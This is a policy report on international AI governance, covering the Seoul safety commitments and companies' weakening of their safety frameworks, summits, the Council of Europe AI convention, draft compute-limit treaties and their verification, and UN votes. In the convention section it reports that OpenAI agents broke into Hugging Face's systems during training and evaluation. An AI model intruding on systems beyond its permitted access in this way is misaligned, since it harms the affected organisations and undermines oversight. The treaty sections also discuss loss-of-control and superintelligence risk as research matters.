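The most important product of the four summits was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies agreed to them on the first day in Seoul, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later, including the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

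There are eight commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the central ones, under which each company agreed:

- to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards
- to explain what it will do if a model reaches a threshold
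- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold

Companies were to publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit. They also promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes had helped test them.

The promise not to deploy is strong, but it depends on the company-set thresholds that the Scientific Panel later criticised. The commitments also created no body to hear complaints. Bengio welcomed the commitments at the time and said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

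### Did the companies keep their promises?

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check, and twelve of the twenty companies have kept it. That number was still twelve in September 2026, more than a year and a half after the deadline. The eight that have not published one include all three Chinese signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six of the eight: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are IBM and Samsung. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has since signed the public call for red lines on AI.

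Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit doesn't account for all twelve. The pledge and its deadline probably made a difference for the other nine, and there is less evidence that most summit promises have had an effect.

The reporting promise led to a dispute in 2025. In March, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model as a "preview" without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling them and that the British government's institute and other outside testers had checked its models.

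The lawmakers asked Google to define "deployment" as the moment the public can use a model, so that a preview would count. OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 that same year, saying it was "not a frontier model". Both disputes were about how to define a term, and nobody had the authority to settle the definition.

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, examined what the twelve frameworks contain. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. On a scale from 0 to 100%, one researcher scored the first three areas and another scored the fourth. Two more reviewed the results. Vague language such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment.

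The median company scored 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore cannot be blamed on immature science. No company scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would accept. Almost none had a process for finding new kinds of risk, and the companies' plans against loss of control were mostly open research questions.

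These scores measure documents, so a careless company with a long framework could outscore a careful one with a short framework. The standard is deliberately high, since it comes from industries with decades of practice. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The study is most useful for showing which promises are too vague to test.

Companies also rewrite their frameworks unilaterally, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes. The paper argues that when one company lowers its standards, competition pushes the others to follow. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven companies, commitment by commitment. The table sets Zhu's counts beside the 2025 scores. The "weakened" column includes commitments that companies removed or moved to another document.

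| Company | Score in 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Commitments weakened (Zhu) | Commitments strengthened (Zhu) | Commitments added (Zhu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| G42 | 24% | – | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Amazon | 18% | – | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | 43 | 23 | 22 |
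| NVIDIA | 16% | – | – | – |
| Magic | 11% | – | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| Cohere | 8% | – | – | – |

About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. Counting the 173 new commitments as changes too, the share that weakened is just under half. The totals also depend on how much a company had originally promised and how often it revised the text. Anthropic has the most weakened commitments, but it also had some of the longest frameworks. Its 34% is for the May 2025 version, before a major revision in February 2026. That revision accounts for 56 of its 103 weakened commitments.

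Zhu then checked whether readers could learn what had changed from each company's own account of a revision. For 64% of the changes, the account did not state both which commitment had changed and in which direction, though about half of these accounts mentioned the general topic. Companies were more open about improvements, failing to identify 52% of strengthened commitments and 70% of weakened ones. In one threshold, for example, Google DeepMind replaced a mention of a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress with a reference to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

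Claude language models, made by one of the companies under study, did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu checked it. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64% figure is less certain than the finding that most changes to existing promises weakened them.

The frameworks now matter more because two jurisdictions have built them into law. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million for breaking it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign must give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office. The laws have not stopped companies from changing their frameworks without identifying the changes. Zhu found that companies left 60% of changes unidentified in revisions completed before 2026 and 67%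 in later ones, though there are too few revisions to tell whether the difference is meaningful.

The Seoul commitments let companies decide what their frameworks contain, so a law that fines a company for breaking its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. Governments that rely on these frameworks will have to set minimum standards for them.

### The network of AI safety institutes

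In the annex to the Seoul Declaration, ten countries and the EU committed to work together on the science of AI safety. Six months later, officials launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed the annex. China and India have bodies that work on AI safety, but neither country belongs to the network.

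The founding statement tasked the members with advancing AI safety, helping governments understand the risks and suggesting ways to reduce them. They began with a joint test in late 2024, in which American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Later exercises covered safeguards in several languages and then AI agents, including their ability to commit fraud or hack into systems. The members wanted to improve their testing methods and did not certify any model as safe.

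The British and American institutes then dropped the word "safety" from their names, as did their international network. The British institute replaced it with "security" in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later. In December 2025 the members, meeting in San Diego, renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the aim as building trust and supporting "confident adoption" of AI.

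Most of what the members agree on is good laboratory practice. Testers should know what a test is for, publish enough detail for others to repeat it, state their uncertainty, and check whether safeguards work in different languages. They have not agreed whether a test should start from a theory of how a capability could lead to real harm. This is a serious gap for safety, because without such a theory a government can't judge from a test score how worried it should be.

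In July 2026, twenty months after its launch, the network completed its first guide to best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guide is for independent evaluators and covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. Members plan to work on AI agents next. They have no power to demand access to a model, and they are not developing the shared thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul.

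But the network has survived, and the United States is still a member even though its government rejects global governance of AI. This is probably partly because the work is technical, cheap and non-binding. If governments ever agree on a threshold, they will need testers in different countries who can measure the same model and get the same result. The network is the only product of the summits that brings this closer.

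### What summits can and cannot do

Summits can produce results quickly. The companies made their commitments six months after Bletchley, whereas UN members took eleven months to settle the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Officials have to finish a text before the leaders meet, and companies attend, so they can make their own pledges. Tom Lue of Google DeepMind said in Seoul that the companies' agreement showed the value of "focused international Safety Summits".

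Inviting only some countries helped at the Bletchley summit, because the group was small enough to negotiate quickly but still included both China and the United States. No UN body has since agreed on language as strong as the Bletchley text, but the countries Britain left out had no say in it.

The same freedom also causes the summits' weaknesses. Each host sets a new agenda, and the name has changed from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact", which Kratsios called "clearly a positive development". The British government that hosted the Bletchley summit lost an election in July 2024, and its successor refused to sign the Paris text.

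The summits also have no secretariat. When governments failed to produce the thresholds they had promised in Seoul, there was no staff to continue the work and no duty to explain what had happened.

The summits' drift away from safety had causes besides their format. A new American government took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and many developing countries wanted access to AI more than limits on it. The UN faced the same pressures, and the areas of agreement from its first Global Dialogue also left out frontier risks. A permanent secretariat could have kept the thresholds on the agenda but could not have made the United States accept them.

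### Did the summits become too much like the UN?

By 2026 the summits had lost most of what distinguished them from the UN. The New Delhi declaration was backed by 89 states. Like the UN's Dialogue five months later, the summit focused on access, skills and development and produced no commitment on frontier AI. The presence of AI companies no longer distinguishes the summits either, since company leaders have also briefed the Security Council.

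If the UN meeting and the summits are both broad and vague, there is a stronger case for continuing the UN meeting, because every state can attend and it has a staff. Oweke adds that governments could use the coming review of the Global Digital Compact to start negotiating rules. The summits have no comparable next step.

The summits still have an advantage over the UN in securing American support. The United States endorsed the New Delhi text but largely kept away from the UN's Dialogue and opposed its Scientific Panel. A meeting outside the UN may therefore be the only broad one where American officials will endorse any text. Such a meeting is worth keeping, but in New Delhi their endorsement required leaving the word "risk" out of the text.

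A summit's breadth is easy to reverse, because the host can hold a large public event and also invite a small group of governments and companies to a separate session, as Britain did on the second day at Bletchley.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland offered in January 2026 to host the fifth summit, and the decision was left to the Delhi meeting. The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the UN's second Dialogue in New York. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The summit's two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

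Switzerland has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to shape the programme. She is a promising choice for a summit on safety because CERN is a rare example of many governments running a demanding scientific institution together. Swiss ministries are preparing the event at a cost of about 6 million Swiss francs, and the government says sponsors will have no influence on the agenda. Preparatory meetings are open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

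Oweke saw early signs that Geneva would return to safety and security. The published programme only partly supports this. Safe use is half of the second priority, but the programme does not mention frontier AI, thresholds or the Seoul commitments. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), the Swiss minister Albert Rösti stressed participation by developing countries and closer links between rules, science and practice when he announced the date in July 2026. The Swiss could still ask the eight companies without a framework to publish one before June, and ask the others to list every commitment they have weakened since 2024.

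## What would a binding treaty do, and how far have treaties got?

Several companies have weakened the safety promises they made in Seoul, and no international body could stop them. A treaty could make such promises harder to drop, because each state that joins must implement it at home, usually by passing a law, and answer to the other parties if it fails to. States have concluded one general treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention. It is not yet in force and contains little about frontier systems. Researchers have drafted much stricter treaties on AI safety, but governments have not begun to negotiate any of them.

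### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Canada, Japan, the United States and other non-members helped draft it.

Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), each party must "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A state whose laws already do this need not change them. The main duties are:

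- to protect privacy, equality and human dignity throughout the life of an AI system
- to set rules on transparency and oversight, including on how to identify content that AI has generated
- to give people enough information to contest a decision that relies heavily on AI, and somewhere to complain
- to identify, assess and reduce risks, with testing before first use "where appropriate"
- to assess whether any uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban

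These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, governments can either apply the same duties or take other appropriate measures, according to the European Commission's (2025) proposal that the EU ratify. Each government declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. Norway will apply the duties to companies directly, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, had always wanted the convention to cover private actors. Private companies build nearly all frontier models, so letting governments choose leaves a large gap in the convention's coverage.

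The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided these respect international law. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could itself interfere with human rights or democracy. Some of the worst frontier risks arise at that stage. OpenAI's agents, for example, were in training and evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. A government could argue that the exception for harmful testing covers such a case, but the drafters did not settle the point.

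The convention has no inspectors or penalties. Each party must set up its own independent oversight body and report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. The Conference can interpret the text, make recommendations and help settle disputes. A party can leave by giving notice, and its withdrawal takes effect a little over three months later.

The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists twenty countries and the EU as signatories as of December 2026. They include the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Ukraine. Only the EU has ratified the convention, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member.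 Even if four more signatories ratified this month, it would not enter into force until 1 April 2027. The United States looks unlikely to ratify under a government that rejects global governance of AI. China has not signed, and because it took no part in the drafting, it could join only after the convention enters into force and only if every party agreed.

The convention offers very little for frontier safety. It never mentions frontier or general-purpose AI, and it sets no limit on a model's capabilities or on the computing power used to train it. The closest provisions are the duties on testing and risk management, and a requirement that parties exchange information about risks that emerge in research. The convention also requires little new of the EU, the only party to have ratified it, because the EU already had the AI Act. The preamble allows for later agreements on specific issues,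 so the parties could in principle add one on frontier systems, but neither of the two countries that build most of these systems is likely to be a party.

### Proposals for a safety treaty

Most of the proposed safety treaties would base their limits on training compute, the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute usually produces a more capable model, and it requires specialised chips that come from a few manufacturers and that inspectors can count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals and found little agreement on where to set the limit. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, would start at 10²¹ FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI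 would start at 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher. For comparison, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴.

The table compares four treaty designs, ranging from a general convention that states could sign before agreeing on details to a ban they would have to enforce from the start.

| Design | Trigger | Main duties | Who inspects | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention (Cass-Beggs and others, 2024) | Two levels of risk, "tolerable" and "unacceptable" | Above the first level, only a joint international laboratory may develop AI. Above the second, nobody may until adequate controls exist | Normally a matter for later protocols | Normally a matter for later protocols |
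| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues, 2025) | A compute threshold, then a finding of unacceptable risk | Developers undergo audits, and states pause a model found too dangerous | National AI safety institutes, private auditors and perhaps an international body | None named. States enforce the pause |
| Certification of jurisdictions (Trager and others, 2023) | 10²⁴ FLOP | States license developers and restrict trade in AI with uncertified states | A new International AI Organisation | Loss of certification, and with it trade |
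| Ban on superintelligence (Scher and colleagues, 2025) | 10²² FLOP for monitoring and 10²⁴ for prohibition | States declare their chips, stop large training runs and restrict research | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Closer monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and possibly force |

Cass-Beggs and co-authors list nine possible protocols to their framework convention, on sharing AI's benefits, addressing global risks and making legitimate decisions about advanced AI. Governments could join the convention while they still disagreed about the hardest questions, but they might never get to them. States adopted the UN's climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding emission targets did not enter into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified that protocol. Villalobos and Maas, who also favour a framework convention for AI, therefore suggest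 listing the protocols at the outset with a timetable, and settling the means of verification in the convention itself. This is good advice, though every detail settled at the outset makes the convention harder to sign.

Under the conditional treaty, Scholefield and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to choose a compute threshold and revise it. Public testers would examine each model above the threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much compute they use. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to pause that model's development, but the treaty would not stop AI development in general. The rules would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

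This design would require less of states than a ban, but it depends on tests that are not yet good enough. The British institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. Much therefore depends on whether danger or safety has to be proved. Righetti wants tests that would plainly persuade a government to act, such as a trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. This approach may let a dangerous model through. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their systems are safe, which they concede nobody can yet do fully, so their approach may block nearly every model.

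Trust is also a problem, because an institute may get deep access only to models built in its own country. The United States would then have to accept a Chinese institute's finding that a Chinese model was safe, and China would have to accept American findings about American models.

Trager and co-authors would avoid some of this by having an International AI Organisation inspect governments instead of models. It would certify states that enforce common standards on civilian AI. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, and cloud companies could refuse to serve unlicensed developers. Some evidence supports using trade this way. A 2022 review by Hoffman and others, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, found that treaties have mostly failed to achieve their aims, but that those on trade or finance and those with enforcement mechanisms have done better.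 The penalty works only if the certified market is the one everybody needs. If the United States stayed out, certified states would have to restrict their imports of American AI, and few could afford to.

### The draft ban on superintelligence

The most detailed draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to control an AI system substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify not building one. They want a halt that could last for decades, which would be far stricter and more precise than anything in the public call for red lines.

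Their draft sorts new training runs by size. A run below 10²² FLOP needs no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must submit its code and data for review and use only methods from an approved list, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve the run in writing. Runs above 10²⁴ are illegal. The draft also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, because between 50 and 100 models had already passed the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025 and many had published weights. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

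A limit on compute would not be enough by itself, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. The draft requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be monitored. After three more years of progress at that rate, a single H100 could do what 16 do now. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as the design of more efficient AI chips.

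Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think governments could enforce the restriction because only about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies. Officials could interview them, monitor their employment, and offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. These measures might expose a large secret project, but a few people testing a new idea on ordinary computers could easily escape notice. The research ban is the hardest part of the draft to verify, and the compute limits depend on it.

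An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty. The head of the technical body could tighten a threshold for up to 30 days without waiting for the Council. Most other important decisions, including whether to order a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site, would need the consent of both governments, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each side use satellites and intelligence services to check on the other, but its formal inspections would be much more effective against third countries than against the two leading AI powers.

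The penalties rise from extra monitoring to the surrender of chips and then to sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows pre-emptive action against a project to build superintelligence, citing the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. This justification is legally doubtful, because Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not obviously an attack. Bombing a rival's data centre could also start the kind of war that the treaty is partly meant to prevent.

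Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, everyone would lose some benefits of better AI, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They argue that superintelligence in the hands of one company or government would threaten freedom far more. Whether the treaty is worthwhile depends mainly on how likely a disaster is and how soon it could come, and experts disagree widely about both. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The draft also allows governments to start gradually with transparency and confidence-building measures, which could be useful even to those that reject the ban.

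### How other states could check

Verifying a limit on large training runs would begin with a declaration. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each state has 120 days to register every chip cluster above the 16-chip limit, with its location and the type and number of its chips. The state must then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Governments could do most of this now by requiring companies to report, comparing the reports with sales records, and ordering cloud companies to identify their customers.

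The other parties then need to know whether the register is complete. Their intelligence services can look for the buildings, heat and electricity use of large data centres, and trace chips through customs and financial records. Scher and colleagues judge that a site with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think a site with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, which is not a UN member but already accepts nuclear inspections through a special arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

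These estimates suggest that the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be hard to enforce. By the draft's own figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach it. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would need only about 12 days, and inspectors might never find the cluster. States could verify a higher limit, near the frontier, much more confidently, at least until more efficient methods reduced the difference. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, so a state in a hurry would have to use a site large enough for others to detect.

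Even when inspectors know where chips are, they have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one (inference). Training has so far needed much faster connections between chips than inference, so slower cables would allow inference but make large training runs impractical. In future, tamper-resistant features in the chips could report what the chips are used for. Scher and colleagues think robust versions need another two to five years of development, plus time to install them. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or the owners would have to switch the chips off.

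The 2025 draft also assumes that inference is fairly harmless. Models at the time did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, but AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so inspectors would also need to know what the running models were working on. Scher and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring could become much harder, or even impossible, as models improve.

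On-site inspection is technically possible now, but states have to agree to it. Inspectors could visit declared sites routinely and demand quick access to suspicious ones. The draft allows up to 20 of these "challenge inspections" a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. It follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has allowed challenge inspections since 1997. No state requested one in that convention's first 25 years, partly because accusing another state is politically risky and a clean result would embarrass the accuser. Routine visits may therefore be more useful than the right to demand challenge inspections.

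Scholefield and colleagues rank the methods similarly, with customs and financial records the most feasible, followed by remote sensing, inspections and features built into chips.

In the last step, the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation failed, the Executive Council would choose a penalty. This timetable is fast for diplomacy, but it does not settle what happens if the accused government sits on the Council.

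### The ozone, nuclear and biological weapons precedents

The ozone treaties are the best precedent for a framework convention. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little more than research and cooperation. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 governments strengthened this to a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

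Two features of the Montreal Protocol would suit an AI treaty. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every party without new ratification. An AI treaty could use the same method to lower a compute threshold. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join, and every UN member eventually did. Trager and co-authors propose similar trade restrictions for AI.

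The treaty has no inspection body, but scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in CFC-11 emissions. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. The ozone negotiators also had an easier economic problem, because chemical companies were developing substitutes they could sell, while an AI developer that gives up a more capable model has no equally profitable substitute.

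The nuclear system shows that IAEA inspections can help a treaty work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 now has 191 parties, and only nine countries are known or believed to have nuclear weapons. Inspections explain only part of that success, because alliances and American and Soviet pressure also discouraged countries from building a bomb.

Inspectors also missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran in the 1980s. They regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared, but the programme was elsewhere, and they uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI treaty would need to let inspectors look for undeclared sites from the beginning, because a search that started after a scandal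 could come too late.

Chips, like uranium, are scarce, physical and countable. But physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as the amount to watch for. The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model falls whenever someone finds a better training method, so an AI inspectorate would have to look for ever smaller quantities.

The NPT also places its inspection duties on states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs. A frontier AI treaty would have to restrain the countries leading in AI, so nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer match. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they admitted each other's inspectors and destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of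 breaking it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how a state can break a treaty that has no inspectors. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the treaty, yet in the years after signing, it built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, but the accused or its ally may hold a veto there. Governments spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

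AI companies and governments could make both of those arguments against inspecting data centres. But AI is easier to inspect than biology in one respect, because frontier training still needs thousands of expensive chips, while a small laboratory can produce a dangerous germ. A treaty that banned dangerous AI "development" without inspecting those chips would waste that advantage. It could still stigmatise the activity, as the biological convention does, but a government could not safely slow its own developers relying only on a rival's promise.

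### Are treaties too slow?

The record of treaties is more mixed than critics suggest when they warn that AI may change beyond recognition before a treaty takes effect.

| Treaty | Serious talks began | Opened for signature | In force | Wait after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 2 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 20 months |
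| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 35 months |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 15 months |
| INF Treaty | 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6 months |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2022 | September 2024 | Not yet | 27 months so far |

The Montreal Protocol took about two years from the start of formal talks to entry into force. Negotiators finished the text of the test ban, the fastest case, in less than two weeks in July 1963, after five years of failed talks. They succeeded partly by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to detect from abroad. AI negotiators could copy this by starting with the largest data centres and leaving small clusters for later.

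Even these speeds are slow for AI. At the slowest pace in the Scientific Panel's range, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would grow about sevenfold in the 20 months that the NPT took to enter into force after it opened for signature. A treaty might keep up if it let a technical body revise the treaty's limits, subject to a later vote, but governments would have to trust that body with decisions worth billions of dollars to their companies.

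The Council of Europe convention is among the slowest in the table even though it requires little of its parties, so weak duties do not guarantee speed. The INF Treaty required far more but took effect six months after it was signed, because the US and Soviet governments both wanted it by then. It had taken them six years to get to that point, during which the talks collapsed once and the Soviet Union changed leaders three times. Ratification was therefore a small part of the delay.

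States that do agree can also apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main set of world trade rules, this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization took over in 1995. The United States and China could do the same with an agreement to declare their largest data centres, and start exchanging lists while their lawyers and legislators worked on the rest.

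## Why do states find it so hard to agree?

The United States and China could exchange lists of data centres without asking anyone else, but at the UN 193 states have a say. Their interest in AI has grown faster than their ability to agree about it. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke in the Assembly's annual debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five four years earlier. Fewer mentioned climate change or human rights in 2026. Two months after the debate, the Assembly's Second Committee split over a resolution supporting two bodies that the same states had created without a vote.

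### How the votes have gone

The table lists the Assembly's main decisions on AI since August 2025. The figures for the three military texts come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Date | Subject | Yes | No | Abstained | Who voted no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | Consensus | – | – | Nobody |
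| Late 2025 | AI in the military | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Late 2025 | AI in the command of nuclear weapons | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Late 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's members | 117 | 2 | 2 | Paraguay, United States |
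| November 2026 | Russia's draft on AI governance (committee vote) | 79 | 57 | 47 | The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and others |

In autumn 2026, 163 states also voted for a new resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The United States is the only country that voted no in every vote recorded in the table. Its opposition is recent. In 2024 it voted for a similar resolution on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In August 2025 it let the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue pass, but six months later it insisted on a vote on the Panel's members.

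The vote to approve the Panel's members was lopsided, but 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not take part. The 117 states that voted in favor make up about 61% of the membership. Ukraine abstained even though it supports the Panel, because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated.

### The vote on Russia's draft

Reports of the November vote give different numbers of abstentions. Accounts that rely on Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, Dmitry Chumakov, give 42, including those in Kommersant and in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes gives 47 and attributes it to the UN's press release. The UN's figure is more likely to be right, because it would mean that 183 states voted, the same number as on another of the committee's texts, about sand and dust storms. With Chumakov's figure, the total would be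 only 178. The same 193 states sit in the full Assembly, so its vote in December is unlikely to change the result much.

Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored Russia's draft. The 13-paragraph text affirms the UN's central role in coordinating the global discussion of AI, and stresses technology transfer, digital sovereignty, and cultural and linguistic diversity. It also calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Russia wanted governments to use the draft to review the first year of the Panel and the Dialogue.

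The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported that other governments had accused Russia of starting a parallel negotiation, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue, and focusing too much on open-source technology. Chumakov said that Russia had removed the most contentious passages and had not set out to break the consensus on AI. In his view, some states voted no because they did not want the text to prioritize helping developing countries, or to express concern that a few companies and states control the technology.

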